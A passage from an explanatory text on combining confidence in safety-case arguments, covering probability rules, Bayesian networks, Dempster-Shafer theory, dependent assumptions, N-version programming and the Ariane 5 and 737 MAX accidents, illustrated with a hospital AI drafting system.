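This is the product of conditional safety and assumption coverage, applied to a single step. Strictly, the first factor should be confidence in the subclaim *given that the side-claim is true*. Bloomfield and Rushby instead use unconditional confidence in the subclaim, because they generally expect the side-claim not to affect it. They call this conditional independence and tell assessors to estimate the conditional probability directly when it doesn't hold.

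The independence assumption could fail in the hospital. One subclaim is that a pharmacist who checks a dangerous draft misses the danger at most 1 time in 10, and the side-claim is that pharmacists check at least 98 orders in 100. If managers reach 98 by making pharmacists work faster, the side-claim becomes true but the subclaim may become false. The sum-of-doubts rule limits how much the product can overstate confidence that both claims are true. If the assessor is 90% confident in each claim, the product is 81% and the true figure can't be below 80%. If she is 70% confident in each, the product is 49%, but the true figure could be as low as 40%. The independence assumption matters more when confidence in each claim is low.

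### Diverse and overlapping evidence

Software should contain no unreachable code, meaning code that never runs in normal operation but that a fault might activate. Suppose the assessors are 95% confident from testing that there is none, and 90% confident from static analysis, in which a program examines the code without running it. If the two methods fail independently, both have to be wrong for the claim to lack support, so the assessors multiply the doubts:

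0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

With two methods combined, Bloomfield and Rushby's confidence rises to 99.5%. They then add a side-claim that the methods are diverse. If confidence in that side-claim is 90%, the total falls to 89.5%.

They take this as a sign that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But 89.5% is less than the 95% that testing provides on its own, so extra evidence seems to have made the assessors less confident. This happens because the side-claim rule gives no credit when the side-claim is false. If the two methods turn out not to be diverse, the assessors still have the test results. Counting them gives

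0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99.

The independence assumption can matter a great deal for weaker evidence. Two subclaims at 49% each combine to 74% if they are independent. Without that assumption, the combined figure could be anywhere from 49%, if both rule out exactly the same scenarios, to 98%, if they rule out entirely different ones.

At one extreme, static analysis finds nothing that testing would have missed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this containment, and the combined confidence is then the larger of the two figures, 95%. They see little use for it except as a cautious lower limit when the assessors can't justify independence. Combined confidence is at least 95% however the two methods are related, which confirms that 89.5% is too low.

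Multiplying doubts makes sense only if either line of evidence could establish the parent claim on its own. The hospital's argument needs all four of its assumptions, so an assessor who multiplied her doubts about them (0.04 × 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.01) would wrongly report 99.99998% confidence instead of 90%.

### Partitioned claims

Some arguments divide a claim into parts that don't overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby's example attributes 60% of the risk to Hazard 1 alone, 30% to Hazard 2 alone and 10% to everything else, including both hazards at once. The assessors are 90%, 95% and 80% confident in the subclaims for these parts. The weighted average is

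0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.905.

A side-claim states that the three parts are separate and leave nothing out. With 99% confidence in it, the total is 89.6%.

Whether the average is appropriate depends on the parent claim. Suppose the claim is that the system will cope with the next hazardous situation. If 60% of such situations involve only Hazard 1, 30% only Hazard 2 and 10% something else, then the average of 90.5% is correct by the law of total probability.

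The claim that the system copes with every hazard is false if any subclaim is false, so confidence in it can't exceed the 80% confidence in the weakest subclaim. Multiplying the three confidences gives 68%, and adding the doubts gives a lower bound of 65%. The average can be high even when the assessors know the claim is false. If they were certain that the system copes with Hazards 1 and 2 but fails in the remaining cases, the average would be 90%.

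Safety cases often claim that every hazard is under control. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the partition rule for arguments over hazards, operating conditions and the components of a larger system, and a system that needs all its components raises the same problem. In an example about testing software, they also take a plain average of 99% confidence in the specification, 97% in the test results and 92% in the test oracle to get 96% confidence that the software is correct. The oracle's correctness is an unsupported assumption in this example, and an argument that doesn't address what happens if the oracle is wrong can't justify more than 92% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the average ignores dependencies between these subclaims.

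### Claims that build on each other

Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the seven-day claim about cyberattacks. After including the side-claims about evidence, Barrett and colleagues had put confidence in detection, revision and removal at 48%, 81% and 56%. The developer can't revise the safety case in response to an attack that nobody has detected, so each subclaim takes the success of the previous one for granted. The chain rule of probability then applies:

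P(all three) = P(detection) × P(revision given detection) × P(removal given both).

The result is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%, exactly what the product rule gives. So Bloomfield and Rushby consider the product rule exact for this part of an AI safety case, although they no longer recommend it for general use.

The 22% figure is exact for the claim that all three stages meet their deadlines, which is stricter than the parent claim. The developer could take two days to detect an attack and three to revise the case, and still remove the model within a week. Barrett and colleagues note that a quick revision would leave more time for the removal. The parent claim is therefore somewhat more likely than 22%, but calculating how much more would require estimates of how long each stage takes.

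The next table shows how much the choice of rule matters. In Bloomfield and Rushby's comparison, three subclaims have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | All are needed, and their relation is unknown |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | All are needed, and they are independent |
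| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | Each builds on the one before |
| Plain average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) ÷ 3 | 0.85 | One of three equally likely situations will occur |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | One of three situations will occur, with known weights |
| Containment | The largest of the three | 0.90 | Any one is enough, and they overlap completely |
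| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | Any one is enough, and they fail independently |

The doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150, depending on the rule. An assessor who picks a rule makes a claim about how the subclaims are related, and the safety case should defend that claim like any other. Bloomfield and Rushby still suggest the two older rules as a supplement, because a sharp drop in total confidence can draw attention to a weak subclaim or many small doubts.

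### Bayesian networks

None of these rules works well when one fact affects several claims in different ways. A Bayesian network can represent these effects in a diagram, where each node is something uncertain and each arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it. The assessor gives every node a probability for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When she learns the value of one node, software updates the probabilities of the others.

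Suppose a hospital's drafting system takes its maximum doses from a reference list, and the testers use the same list to judge the drafts. The network has three nodes: whether the list is correct, whether the system is safe, and whether it passes the test. Arrows run from the first node to the other two, and from the second to the third. The assessor is 95% sure the list is correct. She gives the system a 90% chance of being safe if the list is correct and 20% if it is wrong. If the list is correct, a safe system passes 99% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. If the list is wrong, both pass 90% of the time because the testers share the system's error. These numbers are invented.

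| List | System | Probability beforehand | Chance of passing | Probability of this case and a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Safe | 0.855 | 0.99 | 0.8465 |
| Correct | Unsafe | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.0095 |
| Wrong | Safe | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.0090 |
| Wrong | Unsafe | 0.040 | 0.90 | 0.0360 |

The last column adds up to 0.901, of which 0.8555 belongs to safe systems. After a pass, the assessor should therefore be about 95% confident that the system is safe (0.8555 ÷ 0.901). If she had left out the arrow from the list to the test and assumed that testers always judge as well as they do with a correct list, she would have got 98.4%.

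About four-fifths of her remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the list is wrong, and her belief in the list is still 95% after the pass. A second pass judged by the same list would raise her confidence in the system only to about 96%, while checking the list and finding it correct would raise it to about 99%.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks for steps with complex dependencies, and think they are most useful for answering "what if" questions like these. They warn that no software can derive a suitable network from a safety case, because the case doesn't record how its subclaims depend on each other. A person has to work out those dependencies. The probability tables also grow quickly, since a yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 1,024 probabilities.

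Errors in a network can be hard to spot. In their own example, Bloomfield and Rushby report a 33% chance that an incorrect system passes its tests, but the probabilities they give allow at most 30%. They describe those probabilities as "plucked from the air", so the error has no practical effect, but a regulator might not notice a similar one in a real safety case.

### Leaving some belief undecided

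A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, lets an assessor distinguish these cases by leaving some of her belief undecided.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain Dempster-Shafer theory with a signal light that is red, yellow or green, seen through an unreliable sensor. With invented numbers, an observer might assign 0.5 of her belief to red, 0.1 to yellow, 0.3 to "red or yellow" and 0.1 to "any of the three". Ordinary probability theory would require her to divide the 0.3 between red and yellow, even with no basis for doing so. Dempster-Shafer theory lets her leave it undivided and report two figures for red. The belief is 0.5, which counts only what she assigned to red itself. The plausibility is 0.9, which counts everything except the 0.1 she assigned to yellow alone.

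A second sensor might support red with 0.6 and leave 0.4 undecided. Dempster's rule combines the two assignments by multiplying each part of one by each part of the other and giving the product to the colors both parts allow. For example, "red or yellow" from the first sensor and "red" from the second both allow red, so 0.3 × 0.6 goes to red. The rule discards the product of any parts that contradict each other, here 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and scales up the rest to add to 1. The belief in red rises to 0.79 and its plausibility to 0.96.

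The rule assumes that the sensors are independent, and it can go badly wrong when they disagree. Suppose one sensor assigns 0.99 to red and 0.01 to yellow, and the other assigns 0.99 to green and 0.01 to yellow. The rule then assigns all belief to yellow, because it is the only colour to which both sensors gave any belief, even though each gave it only 0.01. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take their number as a sign that the question isn't settled. They also object that people who apply the theory to whole safety cases are trying to judge the logic, the counterarguments and the strength of the evidence all at once.

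### Counterexamples and a reply

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety cases. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to examples published by the methods' inventors and looked for absurd results. They found them for nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example to replicate, and one had an example that wasn't a suitable basis for the test.

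One altered example has 21 hazards, each with good evidence that it is under control. The method, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, gives the main safety claim a score of 0.801. Replacing the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggests it is *not* under control lowers the score only to 0.765. Merging 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, then lowers the score to 0.079. Whoever writes the list of hazards could therefore determine the verdict by choosing how finely to divide them.

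Another example varies the confidence that the list of hazards is complete. At 85%, a method based on Bayesian networks gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. At 99.9% it gives 90.0%, and at 0.1% it still gives 86.4%. An assessor who is almost sure that a hazard is missing from the list would hardly be 86% confident that the system is safe.

Counterexamples don't show how often a method fails in practice, and Graydon and Holloway accept that a method could be useful despite some of them. They argue that its inventors have to demonstrate this, and they found little evidence that anyone had. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged sample arguments, and their judgements differed from the method's results by roughly one category on a verbal scale, about as much as the students' own judgements changed when they repeated the task. But the experimenters used the same data to set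 up and test the method. A survey about another method measured only experts' opinions of it. Of 21 safety experts, 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and the other 8 were neutral.

In a 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the absurd results arise because the other methods calculate confidence for arguments that nobody has checked for soundness. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject a subclaim with strong evidence against it before anyone calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexample about incomplete lists of hazards by multiplying the subclaims' combined confidence by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete. If the combined confidence is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in completeness is 85%, 89.9% when it is 99.9%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

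The check for soundness is a weaker defence against hiding one weak subclaim among many strong ones. It would catch a subclaim with 5% confidence, but it might let through one with 80%. Suppose we have 99% confidence that each of 20 hazards is under control, and 80% confidence for one more. The plain average is 98%, although confidence that all 21 are under control can't exceed 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that numerical assessment helps to identify such a weak subclaim, which is true if the reader looks at the individual figures as well as the overall one.

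They also call the objection about dividing hazards contrived. Under their plain average, subclaims at 95% and 50% give 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten smaller ones, all at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They expect a real argument to be divided into natural parts, and confidence to change accordingly when the parts are smaller. Fixing the weights is a more reliable answer. If the ten smaller subclaims together keep the original's half share, the result stays at 72.5%, and dividing them further doesn't change it. But the weights then need their own justification, and Graydon and Holloway found no guidance in the published methods on choosing them beyond the examples given.

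The reply answers particular counterexamples but doesn't supply the tests that Graydon and Holloway asked for. They wanted to know whether different assessors get similar results when they apply the same method to the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Until someone runs these tests, the new rules are best used as Bloomfield and Rushby mainly propose, to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would help.

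Avoiding numbers has its own risks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But they also recall that before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

### How much is known behind the number

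An assessor might assign an assumption a probability of 0.96 because she audited thousands of records, or because 0.96 seemed about right. Once she multiplies it by other numbers, the result doesn't show which. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) draws on the risk researcher Terje Aven's proposal to assess the "strength of knowledge" behind a probability. Knowledge counts as strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, experts broadly agree, there are enough reliable data, and the people involved understand the phenomena well enough to predict them.

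Hafver and colleagues adapt these conditions to safety cases. They ask whether the evidence consistently supports the claim and someone has looked for evidence against it, whether the interpretation of the evidence is uncontroversial, whether the source is trustworthy and free of conflicts of interest, and whether the methods are sound. If a claim fails any of these tests, assessors may still treat it as an assumption, provided that someone can enforce it, or can detect when it becomes false and respond. Otherwise they mark it "uncertain".

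They go further than Aven's proposal and drop the numbers altogether. Every claim is true, false or uncertain. If a side-claim is true, its parent claim takes the value that the subclaims give it. If the side-claim is false or uncertain, the parent claim is uncertain, whatever values its subclaims have.

One example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that it detects cracks as well as experts who inspect the structure in person. The tool matches experts on a set of test images, and this finding is well supported. But nobody has settled whether experts find more cracks in person than in photographs, so the top claim is uncertain. A high score on the test images can't compensate for this, as it could if confidence were averaged across the claims.

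Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases. Because it uses no numbers, it also can't show which uncertain claim matters most. An assessor can avoid this second problem by keeping the number and reporting the strength of knowledge beside it. For the hospital's four assumptions, the result might look like this.

| Assumption | Probability | Basis | Strength of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
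| Patients resemble those in the tests | 0.96 | Opinion of two doctors | **Weak** |
| Records are correct and current | 0.97 | Audit of one ward | **Weak** |
| Pharmacists check at least 98 orders in 100 | 0.98 | Audit across many shifts | Strong |
| The model in use is the version tested | 0.99 | Direct comparison of files | Strong |

The doubts still add up to 0.10, so the bound is still 0.90. But if one of the two doctors puts the first probability at 0.80 and the other puts it at 0.99, the bound could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.93. A manager who saw only the 0.90 would not know how much it depends on that one probability.

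## What goes wrong when assumptions depend on each other or on the deployment context?

The hospital's records are probably more accurate on a general ward than in the emergency department, where staff often treat patients before updating their files. The AI system may also draft worse medication orders for emergency patients, because their cases are harder. Single figures for assumption coverage and conditional safety average over these differences, so multiplying them can give the wrong answer.

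### Averages taken in different places

Let a context *c* be any set of conditions that the system meets in use, such as a ward or a type of shift. Consider a single order, where *X* means that the patient's record is correct and "safe" means that the draft is not dangerous. Adding up over all the contexts gives

P(safe and *X*) = sum over *c* of P(*c*) × P(*X* given *c*) × P(safe given *X* and *c*).

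Like the two-factor product, this sum is a lower bound on P(safe). Suppose the hospital has only two contexts, with these invented figures.

| Context | Share of orders | Record is correct | Draft is safe if the record is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wards | 80% | 98% | 99% |
| Emergency department | 20% | 60% | 90% |

The sum is

0.80 × 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 0.884.

Assumption coverage is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.904, so the two-factor product is right only if conditional safety is 0.884 ÷ 0.904, or about 0.978. This is the average safety over orders with correct records, 87% of which come from the general wards and 13% from the emergency department. Each context *c* must be weighted by P(*c* given *X*), its share of use when the assumption *X* holds.

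A test set rarely has those weights. If 95% of the test cases come from the general wards, the tests will give a conditional safety of about 0.986 and a product of 0.891, which is too high. Matching the test set to the hospital's 80-to-20 mix gives 0.972 and a product of 0.879, which is slightly too low because correct records are more common on the wards where the drafts are safer. If records were most accurate where patients are hardest to treat, perhaps in intensive care, matching the hospital's mix would instead give a product that is too high.

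These errors are small because the coverage of 0.904 came from the whole hospital. An assessor who audits the records and tests the system only on the general wards, where both are easiest to do, will get 0.98 × 0.99, or 97%, when the true figure is 88%. (If a system can tell a test from real use, the test is a context of its own.)

The sum also changes with the mix of contexts. If the emergency department's share of orders rises to half, the sum falls from 0.884 to 0.755, even though the model and the value for each department stay the same.

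### Two safeguards in a staffing crisis

Assumptions can depend on each other for the same reason. For two assumptions *A* and *B*, the covariance measures how far they tend to hold together:

Cov = P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A*) × P(*B*).

It is zero if they are independent and positive if each is more likely to hold when the other does. Rearranging gives the probability that both hold:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*) + Cov.

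The probability that both fail is 1 − P(*A*) − P(*B*) + P(*A* and *B*). Substituting the previous line gives

P(both fail) = [1 − P(*A*)] × [1 − P(*B*)] + Cov.

The same covariance appears in both formulas with the same sign, so positive dependence helps an argument that needs both assumptions by exactly as much as it harms one that needs only one of them. The change matters far more in the second case because the probability that both assumptions fail is usually tiny to begin with.

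Suppose a dangerous draft reaches a patient only if the pharmacist and the nurse who gives the drug both fail to stop it. On ordinary days each of them fails 0.1% of the time. In a staffing crisis, which makes up 2% of use, each fails 45% of the time. Within each kind of day their failures are independent. Overall, each safeguard fails with a probability of

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.45 ≈ 0.01.

An assessor who assumes independence squares this and predicts that both will fail for 1 dangerous draft in 10,000. The true figure is

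0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.45² ≈ 0.00405,

or about 1 in 250. Practically all of these joint failures happen in a crisis. The covariance is about 0.00395, and it raises the probability of joint failure fortyfold. The same 0.00395 raises the probability that both safeguards work from 98.0% to 98.4%, which hardly anyone would notice.

| Crises as a share of use | Each safeguard fails | Both fail, assuming independence | Both really fail | Both really work |
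|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.8% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 250 | 98.4% |
| 20% | 9.1% | 1 in 120 | 1 in 25 | 85.9% |

An audit that measures the two safeguards separately can't reveal the dependence, even if it includes the right share of crisis days. The auditor has to check whether both failed on the same order, and she has to do so on crisis days. If crises fall on 2% of days at random, an audit of 30 randomly chosen days has a 55% chance of including no crisis days. She would then probably estimate each failure rate at 0.1% and predict one joint failure per million orders.

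The conditions a second safeguard depends on can matter more than its overall failure rate. Suppose an automatic dose limit replaces the nurse's check and misses 1% of dangerous drafts on every kind of day. The limit is no more reliable overall than the nurse, but its failure rate doesn't change in a crisis, so the covariance is zero and both safeguards fail for only 1 draft in 10,000. If crises rise to 20% of use, both fail for about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 25 for the pharmacist and the nurse.

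### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several people or teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions at once and takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, the vote can be far more reliable than any single version.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would examine radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and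 compared the outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together in about 127 of the million tests, but this happened in 1,255. Three or more would be expected to fail together in less than one test, but this happened in 704. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

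The students' backgrounds don't explain the result. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those inputs too. If their failures were independent, we would expect less than one shared failure. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

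The experiment was limited to programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other applications. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that it is useless.

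#### Why separate work doesn't give separate failures

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain such results with two probability models, one by Eckhardt and Lee and the other by Littlewood and Miller. The models start from the idea that some demands are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a program written by a certain method fails on a given demand. For two programs written separately by that method, the chance that both fail on the demand is θ². Averaging over all the demands in the operational profile gives

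P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that the two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and more often unless every demand is equally hard. The difference is the variance in difficulty across demands, which can't be negative. Suppose 1 demand in 100 is hard, each program fails on 10% of the hard demands, and neither ever fails on the others. Each then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 demand in a million, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000.

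The hard demands have the same effect as the hospital's staffing crises. The students worked independently, just as the pharmacist and the nurse failed independently on any given day. But when one program fails, the demand is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and Miller let the two programs come from different methods, with difficulties θ_A and θ_B. The chance that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities plus Cov(θ_A, θ_B). If the demands that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independence predicts. This is a good reason to use methods with different weaknesses instead of just keeping two teams apart. But an assessor can't learn the covariance by testing each program separately. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that diversity can certainly improve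 reliability, but that there is very little evidence of how large the average improvement is, and that estimating the benefit for a particular system remains very difficult.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of the same program now that language models have made programs cheap to write. If students at two universities made the same mistakes, we should not assume that programs written by one model, or by models trained on similar text, will fail independently.

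#### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby suggest a way around the unknown covariance. At Sizewell B, the shutdown software runs to about 100,000 lines, while the backup is a much simpler hard-wired system. Nobody would claim that the first is free of faults, but somebody might make a serious case that the second is. Let *p*_A be the chance that the complex system fails on a demand, and *p*_B the chance that the simple one contains any design fault at all. If the simple system has a fault, assume pessimistically that it fails whenever the complex one does. Then

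P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

If *p*_A is 1 in 1,000 and *p*_B is a hypothetical 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is valid here because the difficulty of a particular demand does not affect whether the simple system contains a fault. If both values are known, learning that the simple system is imperfect does not change the probability that the complex system will fail on the next demand.

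In practice the assessor doesn't know the two values, and her doubts about them may be related. For example, if both systems rely on the same mistaken description of the reactor, *p*_A and *p*_B are both higher than she thinks. She then has to average the product over her beliefs, which reintroduces a covariance. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, she can still bound the result with only three estimates. In the hospital, the possibly perfect system might be a dose limit implemented in a few dozen lines of code.

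### Two arguments for one claim

Doubts about arguments can also be related. Barrett and colleagues suggest that supporting the same claim with several diverse sub-arguments might increase confidence in AI safety cases. Bloomfield and colleagues call this "argument fault-tolerance" and point out that its proponents give no guidance on how much confidence a second argument adds. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* examines whether diversity benefits arguments as it benefits systems.

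*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) works this out for a simplified case. The claim is that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. One argument, or "leg", is a test of 4,602 demands in which an oracle reported no failures. The other is a mathematical verification that the system meets its specification. Either leg can mislead, because the oracle or the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against an incorrect specification. They use a Bayesian network to calculate the assessor's doubt about the claim.

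In one example, each leg on its own leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. This is a real gain, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. The example is also a favourable one. The specification and the oracle are both wrong with a probability of 10%, when independence would make it 17.5%, so the two errors tend not to occur together. (The paper describes the covariance as 0.075, but its own probabilities make it −0.075.)

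In practice, the errors are more likely to occur together, since people who misunderstand what a system should do may write both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle. In another of their examples, the specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong, instead of the 4% that independence implies. Testing alone leaves a doubt of 7.4%, and adding the verification reduces it only to 6.2%. Their formula would give about 3.2% if the two errors were independent.

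The effect can be much larger. Littlewood and Wright also consider an assessor who has a 20% doubt about the specification and treats the verification method itself as infallible. With that same 20% doubt, the two legs together leave a doubt of 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

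#### When good news lowers confidence

In their strangest example, each leg supports the claim on its own, but adding the second makes the assessor less confident.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 demands without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

After the test, the assessor's doubt is less than 0.04%. When she hears that the system has also passed verification, her doubt rises to 3.3%, almost 90 times as much.

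This happens because she never expected the system to pass. She gave it about a 1% chance of being free of faults, and a correct specification would expose almost any fault, whereas any system would pass against an incorrect one. A pass is therefore roughly a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong, so it raises her probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. She also believes that when the specification is wrong, the oracle usually is too, in which case the 10,006 successes may provide no evidence about the system.

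This can't happen with redundant equipment. If either of two devices is enough to keep a plant safe, adding the second never makes the plant less safe, as long as the second does no harm of its own. New evidence is different because it also changes what the assessor believes about the assumptions behind her existing evidence.

Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs, and some of the example's numbers look unrealistic, such as an initial confidence of more than 99.9% in the specification. They found the example by computer search, and in the same search they found no case where successful tests lowered the confidence from a supportive verification, though in one example the tests raised it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Still, an assessor can guard against the problem by asking beforehand how likely the good result would be if the assumption behind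 it were false.

### An old assumption in a new rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to two identical units, one active and one backup, that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The backup shut itself down, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later.

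Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This assumption held on Ariane 4's trajectory. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody tested the units on it.

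In the context sum, P(*X* given *c*) was close to 1 for the old trajectory and zero for the new one. Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence only for the first figure. The routine wasn't needed after lift-off, but it kept running because of an Ariane 4 requirement that had been useful once, in 1989.

The backup did not help because it was designed for random hardware failures. If each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a random breakdown during a flight, both will break down about once in a million flights. But when two units run the same software on the same data, a software error that stops one will also stop the other. The Board criticises a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" throughout the programme.

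The Board says a ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the problem. It also says the specification of every critical device should state the device's operating limits. Anyone planning to use the device in a new rocket could then compare those limits with the rocket's trajectory. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for complete tests with realistic data before any mission, and for sensors that keep sending their best estimates instead of shutting down.

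### A failure that disables its own safeguard

The Ariane engineers could have found the dangerous context in a flight plan, but a failure can also create a new context. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both accidents, an automated feature called MCAS activated when it should not have. The hazard assessments relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond in a certain way.

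NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines this assumption. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, was concerned that the pilots' responses did not match what the assessments had assumed. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the agency's chairman as saying that the crews had faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time". In the second crash, alarms shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit while the feature repeatedly pushed the nose down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions on Boeing 737* (2019).

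The chance that MCAS fails and the pilots don't correct it is

P(MCAS fails) × P(pilots don't respond in time, given that MCAS fails).

The second factor has to describe how pilots respond when they face all the alarms that the failure sets off. A figure for pilots who face a single clear fault comes from a different context and is likely to be too low. The NTSB found that official guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses without clearly explaining how to account for several alerts at once. It recommended that assessments consider the effect of every alert that might accompany a failure. Aerospace America reports that Boeing had not done this when it first designed the aircraft.

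A hospital could make the same mistake. If an update makes the AI system draft dozens of dangerous orders, pharmacists will have far more to stop and less time for each one. The rate at which they miss dangerous orders in normal conditions would then be a poor guide to their miss rate during the failure. Planting one dangerous draft among a hundred good ones measures only the normal rate. The hospital would have to plant many at once, perhaps in an exercise, to measure the miss rate during a failure.

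### What assessors can do about dependence

#### Allow for any dependence

The most cautious remedy is to use the Fréchet bounds, the most extreme values a combined probability can take when nothing is known about how the parts are related. The sum-of-doubts rule is one of these bounds. When an argument needs both assumptions, using the worst case lowers confidence only slightly. If each of the hospital's safeguards works 99% of the time, both work between 98% and 99% of the time, whatever the dependence. The bounds are severe when either safeguard would suffice. Both could fail together up to 1% of the time, as often as one safeguard alone, so adding the second doesn't improve the worst case.

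Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the alternatives as a "what if" exercise, and investigating the dependence further if it matters. It does matter for the pharmacist and the nurse, because the probability that both fail could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 100. The true value is 1 in 250.

A Fréchet bound holds however the assumptions depend on each other, but it can fail when the deployment context changes. If crises rise from 2% to 20% of use, both safeguards fail for about 4% of dangerous drafts, four times the worst case of 1% given by the bound. The bound was correct for the probabilities used to calculate it, but the change in use has made them out of date.

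#### Estimate the common cause

Engineers often use a common-cause factor, usually written β, for the share of a component's failures that also bring down its partner. If each component fails with a probability of *p*, then

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. β has to be about 40% to produce the hospital's figure of 1 in 250. An assessor who used a value of 5% from another system would predict about 1 in 1,700.

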